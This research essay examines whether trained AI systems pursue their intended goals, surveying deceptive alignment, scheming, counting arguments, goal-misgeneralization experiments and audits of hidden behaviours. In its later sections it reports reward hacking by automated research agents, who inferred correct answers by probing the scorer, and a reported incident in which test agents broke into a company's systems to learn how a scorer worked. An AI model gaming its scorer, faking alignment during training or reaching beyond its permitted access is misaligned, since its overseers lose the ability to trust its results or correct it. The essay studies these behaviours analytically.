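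Whether 50 bits is a little or a lot depends on why training would favour simplicity. If training favours simpler goals because they free up parameters that can improve performance elsewhere, saving 50 parameters makes little difference. But if it favours them because shorter programs take up more of the space of possible parameters, as Wentworth argued, saving 50 bits multiplies a goal's share of that space by 2⁵⁰, about a quadrillion. Carlsmith finds the first explanation more convincing, and his calculation fits it much better than the second.

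Proxies may also be useful earlier in training. To pursue a clean floor by way of its dust sensor, a robot has to learn how its movements affect the sensor reading and how the reading relates to the floor. The second is of no use until the robot can control the reading. Gradient descent favours only changes that help immediately, so it may first produce a robot that is good at lowering the reading. Hubinger and colleagues expect systems to become competent at pursuing proxies before they become aligned, if they ever do.

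A network may be too small to represent the intended goal, in which case its inner objective can only approximate it. A larger network has less of this problem but is also more likely to contain a search.

Developers could avoid some of these pressures by writing the search themselves and training a separate model to predict the reward. Training would then push the criterion towards accurate predictions, even where an inaccurate one happened to lead to good behaviour. In the lamp example, a reward model that predicted reward at the moment of the press would be wrong by ten seconds, and training would correct it. But a reward model trained only on red doors could still be wrong about blue ones.

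### The example of human evolution

Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism passes on, directly or through relatives. It produced brains that can plan, but people mostly plan for other things, such as food, friendship, love and freedom from pain. In the environment where humans evolved, people who got these things tended to have more descendants. Today, many people choose not to have children.

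This example shows the pressures towards proxies. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later. It would also need an inborn concept of genes, because early humans could not have learned about DNA from anything they saw or heard. Pain is a much simpler criterion, because the body signals it directly.

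Hubinger and colleagues call evolution an evocative analogy and do not expect it to withstand close scrutiny. They also describe it as an existence proof to some extent, because evolution produced a planner with objectives of its own. But one case is weak evidence of how often this happens.

Evolution also differs from machine learning in important ways. Evolution shapes the brain only through DNA, and the brain then learns many of its values. Culture also complicates the comparison, as Carlsmith notes. If people want fewer children because of what they have learned from others, their behaviour is weak evidence about which proxies selection itself tends to produce. Early humans could not read about genes, but a language model can read about machine learning, so it has a much better chance of representing its training objective, though it may not adopt it.

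Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes them for supporting this claim with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence. The analogy does seem too weak to support such a confident conclusion on its own, but it is a good reason not to assume that a system will adopt the objective it was selected for.

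A proxy also isn't necessarily dangerous. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* points out that evolution made people care a lot about getting enough food, and that hunger is now fairly cheap to satisfy. An AI with an unintended preference that was just as easy to satisfy might be safe as long as developers satisfied it. It would be dangerous if its best way to satisfy the preference was to get around their control.

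### Four candidates

Carlsmith's example is a model that developers reward for collecting gold coins. If every round gold object in training is a coin, at least four kinds of inner objective could earn full reward.

| Inner objective | Example | What would separate it from the intended goal |
|---|---|---|
| The intended goal | Collect gold coins | – |
| A proxy | Collect round gold objects | A gold medal |
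| Reward itself | Get a high score | A way to change the score without collecting coins |
| An unrelated long-term goal | Have as many paperclips as possible, for all time | A safe opportunity to stop collecting coins |

The model with the paperclip objective collects coins only because it predicts that good performance will help it get paperclips later. The table is simplified, because a real system could have a mixture of these objectives or a set of habits that does not amount to an objective.

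Carlsmith suggests comparing the candidates through a thought experiment in which human technology stops developing and natural selection continues for a very long time. The people who come to dominate might value genetic fitness for its own sake, simply want as many children as possible, or have other long-term aims and spread their genes in order to gain power. It is not obvious which group would dominate, and he offers the thought experiment only as a loose analogy.

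### Would a system pursue reward itself?

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that a system trained by reward will not necessarily want reward. In his account, reward changes the network by strengthening whatever computations led to it. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training then strengthens the computations that dealt with rubbish and bins, and this can happen even if the robot has no concept of the button.

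If a robot has never pressed the button, training has never reinforced that action. If it cares about tidy rooms and can plan ahead, it may even avoid pressing the button, because doing so could change what it cares about.

Turner argues that we shouldn't expect a system to pursue reward just because its training algorithm maximizes reward. The algorithm uses the reward function, but the network doesn't have to contain one. The argument doesn't rule out systems that pursue reward, and whatever a system pursues, its behaviour still has to earn enough reward in training.

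The toy calculation suggests a reason why reward might become the objective after all. Errors in the scoring never put a system that aims directly at a high score behind the other candidates. Such a system cleans the floor when the scoring correctly measures the floor, and produces a good photograph when the scoring depends on a photograph. A proxy may be easier to learn at first, but it loses some of its lead each time it disagrees with the score. On this reasoning, a system is more likely to pursue reward when it understands how developers score it, and when its tasks are too varied for any simple proxy to work on all of them. This too is an inference, and Turner's point about what training reinforces could still show that it is wrong.

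### Behaving well for another reason

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate deceptive alignment with a robot on a 3 × 3 grid. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's inner objective is to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible. There are two training episodes, followed by three in which its parameters stay fixed. If the robot goes to B during training, training changes its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the remaining three.

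The robot would gain from this strategy only under three conditions. Its objective has to extend beyond the current episode and across changes to its parameters. It has to know that training selects it for some objective, and roughly what that objective is. And it has to expect the threat of modification to end, because training stops or because of something it does. A robot that cared only about the current episode would go straight to B, and training would correct it.

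The example also assumes that good behaviour protects the objective. If the robot estimated only a one-in-ten chance that its objective would survive training, waiting would give it 0.3 visits to B on average, compared with one if it went there immediately. With three later episodes to gain, waiting is better only if the estimated chance of survival is above one in three.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the objective may survive because, once a system devotes itself entirely to doing well in training, its objective has little effect on its behaviour, so training puts little pressure on it to change. They say that the objective "crystallizes". Carlsmith points out that the objective could instead drift from one unrelated goal to another, since training would put no pressure on it to stay the same either. Training also continues to adjust the network, and if goals and skills are tangled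 together, some adjustments may change the goals.

If a system learns what its training objective is, two outcomes would be better than deception. Training could gradually change the inner objective into the training objective, or it could make the inner objective refer to the system's own concept of the training objective, much as a person might resolve to do whatever a contract requires. Hubinger and colleagues worry that the second change comes too late, because the system needs the concept first and may by then already be able to deceive.

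The order in which a system's abilities develop affects which objective training favours. Carlsmith points out that before a system understands its training, training will penalise a long-term goal that leads it to sacrifice reward. If training has already given the system an objective close to the intended one by the time it understands its situation, making it deceptive would require a further change that wouldn't improve its score.

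Deception also takes extra computation, because the system has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal and keep checking whether it is safe to stop behaving well. Carlsmith compares this extra computation with the parameters saved by having a simpler goal. If a network can take up to 10,000 steps in sequence and deciding to behave well takes ten of them, deception uses 0.1% of its computation. By his rough estimate, a concept such as honesty takes up at most about a millionth of the parameters of a trillion-parameter model. The share of computation used is therefore at least about 1,000 times the share of parameters saved.

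He treats this as a toy calculation, since there is no fixed way to convert steps into parameters. It also applies less well to models that reason at length in text. Such a model might decide once and then act on the decision for a long time. If it has 500,000 steps, the same ten steps are 0.002% of the total, which is only 20 times the saving. Having to keep looking for a safe opportunity would use more steps, especially if developers set convincing traps.

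### Counting the possible goals

Carlsmith calls a system a schemer if it does well in training in order to gain power for itself or other AIs later. According to a simple counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer because more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific objective to do well, such as collecting coins, collecting round gold objects or getting a high score. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because paperclips, staples and happiness all give it the same reason to behave well.

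Carlsmith does not fully accept this version, which he calls the strict counting argument, because training might favour one class of objectives over another regardless of how many objectives each class contains. He compares it to guessing where someone had dinner. Knowing that there are ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one doesn't settle the question if we don't know which food that person prefers.

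In his own version, the hazy counting argument, he claims only that there seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight unless there is a reason training would avoid it. He admits that this is "not especially principled". Overall, he puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans and understands its situation, if developers train it by standard methods on varied, long tasks.

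Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, put it at perhaps 0.1% or less. They reply with a parallel argument whose conclusion is known to be false. In an experiment they cite, a network learning to add pairs of four-digit numbers trained on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. An astronomical number of functions give the right answers to those 992 problems, and practically all of them give wrong answers to most of the others. By this argument, the network should almost certainly fail on new problems, but it learns to solve them.

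A network can fit its training data and still do badly on new data. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained such networks. These networks were often close in parameter space to the ones that ordinary training finds, but their accuracy on new data was below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. Gradient descent therefore doesn't choose at random among the functions that fit the data.

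They think the problem with counting arguments is that they rely on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability if there is no reason to favour any of them. The results then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", everything has a probability of 50%. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose a triangle with three equal sides has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose the chord. If we choose its endpoints at random, the chance is 1/3. If we choose a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, the chance is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the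 circle, the chance is 1/4.

### What is left of the counting argument

Evan Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that they should have counted parameter settings, because training selects parameters. Simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones do. In Wentworth's example of the 100 switches, a general method of addition might need particular settings for 20 of them, while a table of memorized answers might need 60. The general method would then correspond to 2⁴⁰ times as many settings. Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that networks will generalize.

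With this defence, counting survives the parody but no longer leads directly to schemers, because we would have to know which goals correspond to the most settings. In the comments on the essay, Steven Byrnes gave the example of an instruction that reads "The goal is helpfulness". It takes more bits to write than one that ends after "The goal is" and uses whatever random bits come next as the goal. The goal produced by the shorter instruction could be almost anything.

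The illustration assumes that a network has a general mechanism for pursuing goals, with a separate slot that can hold any goal. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce one. Maintaining a mechanism that can handle every possible goal takes a lot of resources, and training can usually do better by adapting the whole network to its task. The Sokoban network is weak evidence for their view, since its criterion was spread over many weights. Their argument is harder to apply to systems that take on many different goals from users, because a general mechanism would be useful there.

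Another commenter asked what the counting adds once simplicity sets the probabilities. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 throws, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The commenter also pointed out that changing a couple of per cent of the training episodes in the game CoinRun was enough to correct an agent's goal. Byrnes answered that such agents are far too simple to scheme, whereas a capable schemer could behave well in training whatever its goal.

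Carlsmith extended his restaurant example in reply. Suppose the man's city has many more cinemas than golf courses, and we learn that he played golf last week. That shows that the number of venues did not determine how he spent his free time, but it is little evidence about where he had dinner. Similarly, training avoids networks that merely memorize, but this does not show that it avoids schemers. He agreed that direct evidence about what gradient descent favours would matter much more than any count.

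Belrose and Pope offer some evidence of this kind. Deep networks behave rather like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of scheming thought difficult. They also favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically when it notices a subtle sign that doing so is safe. The point about shallow networks is weaker for models that can reason at length in text, although developers may then be able to read that reasoning.

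*Counting arguments in AI safety* concludes that counting should make us uncertain, but not confident of disaster. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under nearly every reasonable way of choosing goals. The reply was that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet legs are common because selection favours them. Nobody knows how hard it is to build a training process that favours safe goals as strongly. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but that evidence is weaker the further the count is from how training really works.

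### Does the inner objective matter at all?

Belrose and Pope object more fundamentally that we may learn little about a system's goals from its inner criterion. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for N possible treatment plans, scores each for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest score. If N is small, the plan depends mostly on what the language model tends to propose, because the model narrows down the possible plans by more bits than the scoring does.

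If N is very large, they expect the planner to find plans that exploit errors in the scoring model, such as having staff clean the operating theatre continually and never operate. They don't expect it to find a plan to blackmail the hospital, because the scoring model was trained on ordinary medical records and would not give such a plan an extreme score.

This is a good argument against assuming that every strong inner search will pursue its objective through clever schemes in the real world. But the criterion still matters, because it is the reason the hospital never operates, which is a serious problem. The example also depends on a score that recognizes surface features of plans. A system that scored plans by their predicted consequences might well rate blackmail highly if it expected blackmail to prevent lawsuits.

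Belrose and Pope also deny that there is always a precise fact about what a system's goal is. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at little black dots. The two went together in the frog's environment, so natural selection could not have favoured one over the other. Fodor saw this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope think he was wrong to assume that the frog has a precise goal. In their view, evolution and training only have to produce the right behaviour in the situations a system is likely to meet.

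That is enough while those situations stay the same. If someone releases the frog in a room full of black beads, it matters which description is closer to the mechanism in its brain, even if no description is exact. The same is true of the red-door agent when it first encounters a blue door.

### Which patterns cause their own selection?

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model to predict an AI's motivations from the consequences of its behaviour in training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post by one of them, explains the model with a causal diagram. A "cognitive pattern" is any computation inside the AI that influences its actions. Some of these actions make training more likely to keep the pattern, so that it still has influence in deployment. The model predicts that the patterns most likely to survive are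 those whose actions do most to get the patterns selected.

The post describes three kinds of pattern that training could favour. Fitness-seekers aim at being selected, or at something closely connected with it, such as reward. Schemers aim at being selected because it will give them power to pursue something else. Kludges are collections of proxies that happened to work in training, such as flattering the user. If one way of behaving is best for being selected, the ideal version of each pattern will behave that way, so they can't be told apart by their behaviour in training.

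The model does help us assess whether training favours the intended goal. If developers' scoring contains errors that a system can exploit, all three patterns will exploit them, and a system that sincerely pursues the intended goal will score lower. The model therefore leads to the same conclusion as the toy calculation, that training favours whatever the scoring rewards in practice. It doesn't depend on counting goals either, but to choose between the three patterns we would still need to know which one gradient descent reaches most easily.

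The criterion that training favours affects how a model behaves afterwards. A kludge will probably not pursue unfamiliar strategies very competently, because its proxies were fitted to training situations. A capable reward-seeker could look for new ways to get a high score, including manipulating people. A schemer might try to disable oversight or influence how developers train later models. All three could exploit the same loophole in a test, so seeing a model do this does not show which kind it is. *From personas to intentions* raises a related worry, that training could improve a model's results on alignment tests without changing its underlying motivations. It calls for methods that can distinguish between competing explanations of a model's behaviour.

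*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* also describes what the model leaves out. An AI might think about its own goals and change them, and the author thinks this could turn out to be the main cause of its motivations. AIs might also influence one another, much as culture shapes what people want. He expects such effects to grow once AIs have better memory, communicate more effectively with other copies of themselves and have some control over their own learning. When he wrote the post, he thought AIs were still too unstable for these effects to take hold, because they tended to lose coherence over very long texts and their errors often accumulated.

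## What do trained systems turn out to pursue in experiments?

When several objectives earn the same reward in training, researchers can find out which one a system follows by later changing its surroundings so that the objectives call for different actions. Hubinger and colleagues imagined such a test with red and blue doors. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran almost the same test on a real agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it into mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding cases where the route to the gem passed through the line, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time.

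The reward fitted "reach something yellow" and "reach a diagonal line" equally well, so something else about the network or its training must have favoured colour. If the designers had wanted lines, this would be goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. If the agent had just got lost, that would be a capability failure.

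### The coin and the wall

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

This showed that the agent was not reliably pursuing the coin, but it might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

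The training method also uses a critic, which predicts how much reward will follow from each situation. The actor, which chooses the moves, learns from these predictions. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. But the actor doesn't use the critic when it chooses a move, and it had learned something different. Treating the critic's values as the agent's objective would therefore have led to the wrong prediction that the agent would stop at the wall.

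"Move right" describes the agent's behaviour well, but it may not be the criterion of an inner search. A few learned reactions, such as running when the way is clear and jumping when it isn't, could produce the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

They did test whether the behaviour looks goal-directed in a weaker sense. On a small grid, they compared two explanations of an agent's path: that the agent was trying to reach a particular square, or that it was following an arbitrary table of moves. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for a policy that kept going to the goal's old position, but only 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got lost when its starting point changed. Like prediction-based measures of goal-directedness, this method can show that a goal explains the path, but not how the system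 computes the path.

### Too many keys

In the Keys and Chests task, an agent can mistake a means for an end. The agent collects keys, each of which opens one chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless, possibly because keys gave it a target more often than chests did. A rule like "get keys, and open chests when you come across them" is probably easier to learn than a plan that requires counting how many keys are still needed.

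Occasionally the agent started moving toward the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying, and kept trying to reach them for the rest of the episode. This looks more like a reaction to the sight of a key than a plan for opening chests. But a planner whose map recorded the pictures as real keys would make the same mistake, so this behaviour doesn't rule out an internal search.

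### When the reward contained the answer

The agent in the yellow-line maze could not have learned from its reward whether colour or shape mattered. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose reward did give it enough information to learn what mattered. It earned a point for each apple and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but protected it and destroyed any monster that ran into them.

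The agent was trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always around, and tested on episodes of 200 steps. By the later steps it had often destroyed all the monsters, yet it went on collecting shields and picked up fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Training rewarded the agent for collecting apples but not for collecting shields. However, an agent that always preferred shields did well enough in 25 steps that training put little pressure on it to change. The same problem arose with the button and the lamp.

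The agent's behaviour fell between that of an agent that always prefers shields and that of one that wants them only when monsters are present. No simple objective describes this behaviour exactly, which supports Belrose and Pope's doubt that a system always has one precise goal. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

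In another of their experiments, the agent never stops learning. It earns reward by chopping trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left standing. While the agent was clumsy, getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it was good at chopping, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost no reward for a long time, until it learned to leave some standing. "Chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" came to require different actions because the agent had become more skilled, not because anyone had moved it to a new environment.

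Shah and colleagues also found an unplanned case. An agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed from episode to episode. In training, a second player usually showed it the right order. When the researchers replaced this player with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still followed it and kept losing reward, doing worse than if it had done nothing.

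This agent's input included its reward, so it could see how much it had received. Following the other player had worked throughout training, and the agent kept doing it even when its observations showed that this no longer worked. As Turner's argument about reward would lead us to expect, the agent was therefore not pursuing reward in any straightforward way.

A language model can also pick up an unintended goal from its prompt, with no change to its parameters. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before calculating an expression such as j + o − 6. It then handled one or three unknowns well, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The prompt had told it to give the answer once it knew the value of every variable, so it followed the pattern in the examples instead of the instruction.

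Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by what a model does and what it could quickly learn to do. They state that this definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally, so their examples are evidence about behavioural objectives rather than inner objectives.

### How much variety is enough?

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and doing it in more levels helped further. This supports the idea that a few informative episodes can outweigh many uninformative ones.

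But real training was less efficient than the toy calculation in which ten disagreements made the proxy very unlikely. *CoinRun* (2023), a later attempt to prevent the problem, trained its agents on 100,000 levels. Two per cent of that is 2,000 levels, and more variety still helped beyond that point.

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around that corner, and enlarged the region from one training run to the next. The agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that an agent that goes to the corner first and then looks for cheese loses very little time if the cheese is nearby.

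In *CoinRun*, the agent continued to learn in levels with the coin in other places, but received no information about reward there. The paper presents the result as correct goal generalization. Even without rewards, an agent can learn from such levels that the coin isn't always at the end wall, but not which of the two its designers care about, so the method must determine that some other way. The agent also needs access to the new kind of level before it has to perform well there, which the original experiment didn't allow.

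*CoinRun* also shows how hard it is to measure whether an agent pursues the coin at all. A standard agent did 3.63% better than the baseline. This might reflect a slight tendency to seek coins, or, as the paper points out, the agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. An agent that survives longer bumps into more coins by accident.

Another approach is to search for the informative levels automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of Keys and Chests in which the proxy goal rewards keys as well as chests. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, pursuing the proxy gives similar results to pursuing the true goal. With 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that pursues the proxy takes long detours and reaches the chests late.

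Regret is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. Suppose the agent loses two points in one level out of 1,000 because that level has too many keys. The average loss is 0.002 points per level, which ordinary training could easily neglect. But the regret in that one level is two points, so training to reduce the worst regret would be strongly pushed to concentrate on it. This could give rare, informative levels much more influence, as long as the level generator produces some of them. If every level has more chests than keys, no selection of levels will reveal the proxy.

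### Looking for behaviour that someone has hidden

Researchers can watch a game agent run past a coin, but they may not know which conversations with a language model would reveal an unwanted objective. One way to test their methods for finding such objectives is to train a model to behave in a particular way, teach it not to admit this, and see whether an auditor can discover the behavior.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. They trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described evaluators observing the behaviour in an AI called PRISM-4. When the researchers told the second group of models that they were PRISM-4, the models behaved as the documents described.

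At first the models often confessed when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. One method only showed the models good evasive answers, while the other also penalized confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of preventing confessions gave 56 models.

The auditor, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model at length and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor could always chat with the model and set its instructions, and Sheshadri and colleagues tested what each extra tool added.

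| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts from Petri, an automatic tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Making the model begin its answer with chosen words, with a helper model supplying many variations | 51.6% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model supplying many variations | 58.0% |

Raw text helps because the model is then not answering as an assistant, the role in which it learned to keep quiet. But this tool didn't help the auditor when it had to think of the texts itself. It helped when a helper model came up with them, because the helper tried many different ones.

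How the behaviour was trained into the model mattered even more. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded in over 80% of audits of models trained on documents. For models trained on demonstrations, the gains were modest, and they largely disappeared if training had also penalized confessions. A model that has read descriptions of its own behaviour can repeat them, but one that has only practised the behaviour may have no description to repeat.

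Tools for reading or changing activations are one way to look for an inner criterion. On models trained on documents and with the weaker training against confessions, these tools raised an auditor's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. They made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor often used a tool too little, couldn't separate useful signals from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a good guess.

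An audit of this kind succeeds when the auditor correctly describes what the model does, even if that doesn't establish that flattery or loyalty is the criterion of a search. A model that has learned to praise every user may just have a habit of praising, and the audit would still succeed by finding it. A secret loyalty would be more worrying if the model planned ways to act on it that it hadn't seen in training, but correctly guessing the loyalty doesn't show whether the model would do this.

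### Asking a model to cheat

Researchers deliberately put the hidden behaviours in these audits there, but reward hacking arises without anyone intending it. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by writing a program that works only on the test cases. If training rewards such a program, the model might learn to pursue high scores, or it might learn only that particular trick.

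Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried to reduce bad behaviour by asking for it during training. For example, if the training examples contain programs that only pass the given tests, the prompt requests such programs. The researchers leave out the request after training. In four settings, the models picked up less of the unwanted behaviour without losing much of the ability they were meant to learn. Requests that had brought out more of the behaviour before training also reduced it more after training.

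A plausible explanation is that the request changes what the examples teach. Examples of cheating after an ordinary request teach the model to cheat on ordinary requests, whereas a model that cheats when the user asks for it is only following instructions. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the method as moving the triggers for the harmful behaviour outside the situations that normally come up. The paper's own variant doesn't completely separate the behaviour from those situations. It labels the evaluation in each training example so that the model can learn how its behaviour should differ between weaker and stronger oversight. So far, the evidence for this variant comes from two deliberately small experiments.

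In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models had to solve number puzzles and could alter the program that checked their answers. During training, the prompt mentioned this loophole, and the models exploited it nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers removed the sentence about the loophole, the cheating almost disappeared. The paper concludes that the behaviour depends on the prompt and is not deeply ingrained.

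This counts against a stable drive for score in these two models, since they stopped using the loophole while it was still there. But the removed sentence had indicated that cheating was possible and implied that it was acceptable. A model that pursued a high score but didn't find the loophole without that sentence would also have stopped. A test prompt that described the loophole and forbade its use could separate these explanations. A model that pursued only the score would still cheat, whereas one that had been following instructions would not.

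### Nine automated researchers

More capable models don't need anyone to point out a loophole. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 a research problem about supervision, which was to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. Their measure of success was

PGR = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

where "student" is the strong model's accuracy after this training, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, and "ceiling" is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%, a student that gets 79.4% right has a PGR of 0.97. The agents reached that PGR in five days on judging which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days on established methods and reached 0.23.

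The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues describe four:

- They noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was often correct, and that some of the models that had written the programs in the coding test were right more often than others.
- They trained many times from different random starting points and kept whichever model scored best.
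- They changed individual answers, watched whether the score went up, and so worked out the correct ones.
- In the coding test, they ran the programs to see which worked, instead of learning from the weak teacher.

None of the researchers had predicted any of these. When they closed some of the loopholes, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents just used their submissions more carefully.

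Some of the four hacks are better evidence of an interest in the score than others. Keeping the best of many random starts exploits errors in the score even if nobody intends it, because of the optimizer's curse. Working out the correct answers from changes in the score is stronger evidence, because an agent has to treat the scoring system as a source of information and design a way to query it.

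Even this doesn't show that training had given the agents a lasting desire for high scores. Their assignment defined success as a higher PGR, so they could have taken the goal from the assignment and interpreted it too literally. They also did a lot of real research. One of their best ideas also worked on the held-out mathematics and coding data, and another worked on mathematics but not on coding. One of the ideas showed no improvement beyond noise when tested at the scale of Anthropic's production training. Real research raises the score too, so we can't infer from it whether the agents cared about the research or the number.

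### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* repeated OpenAI's early account that the agents did this to steal the benchmark's solutions.

METR, a non-profit organization that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research later examined the agents' messages and reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed to act mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to get the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary with the same title that this was the most common reason the agents gave for joining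 in, though some gave others, such as finding solutions to their own tasks.

The break-in fits both explanations, so the investigators had to rely on the agents' reasoning to tell them apart. Many of the agents had concluded, often correctly, that nobody could solve their task in the permitted way. They already had what they thought were the right answers, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Like the delivery robot with a missing bridge on its map, they were planning with an inaccurate picture of the world.

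METR's conclusion about motive would be more certain if the investigators had been able to run experiments on the agents, but they could not query the main model. They also had to leave much of the analysis of more than 1,000 long transcripts to other AI agents, which sometimes made mistakes and ran on a model that had itself taken part in the incident. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. Other experiments have also shown that the reasons a model writes down are not always the ones that determine what it does.

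### A drive for score, the prompt or a habit

At least three things could explain why the automated researchers and the OpenAI agents cheated. Training may have given them a stable drive for high scores, whatever the task. They may have taken the goal of passing from the prompt and given the rules too little weight. Or they may have learned habits that earned reward in training, such as looking for a way around any obstacle.

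The interest in the scorer fits well with a drive to score highly. *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*, a Greek news article from Newsbeast, reports that OpenAI's agents also cheated on tests unrelated to cybersecurity, one involving a protein database and another a spreadsheet, which fits such a drive too. In the article, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies the motives of AI agents, says this suggests the cheating has deeper roots. But agents would also cheat on many kinds of test if they had a general habit of getting around obstacles, or if they tended to read every assignment as "pass by any means".

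Some of the agents' behaviour does not fit a simple drive for their own score. METR found that some were willing to fail their own task to give other agents information about the scorer. They could have been pursuing a high score for the group, though several seem to have given up their own chance because they thought it was already lost. A simpler possibility is that they were doing what they had learned to do when another agent asked for help, since a researcher told METR that the agents' training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases.

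The prompt clearly influenced the agents, because it set the task they were trying to pass. *Countdown-Code* shows that one sentence in a prompt can turn cheating on or off in small models. But the OpenAI agents' instructions allowed only one approach, and the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. If they took their goal from the prompt, they did so without adopting its limits on how to reach that goal.

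Habits explain most of the results with game agents, which kept running right or following another player. They explain the behaviour of the OpenAI agents less well. Those agents worked on the scorer for days, compared several approaches and abandoned some that failed. This looks like a search over plans, where the criterion was at least partly whether a plan would get past the scorer. Habits such as listing options and trying the next one after a failure could still produce such a search. The criterion might also last only as long as the assignment.

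An experiment could separate the three explanations by making them predict different actions, as the wall in CoinRun did for "move right" and "reach the wall". Suppose a user gives a model an impossible task and asks it to report honestly whether the task can be done. An automatic scorer, visible to the model, gives points only for a pass. The researchers then vary which tricks would earn a pass.

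| What the researchers change | Drive for score | Goal from the prompt | Learned habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trick familiar from training earns a pass | Uses the trick | Reports that the task is impossible | Uses the trick |
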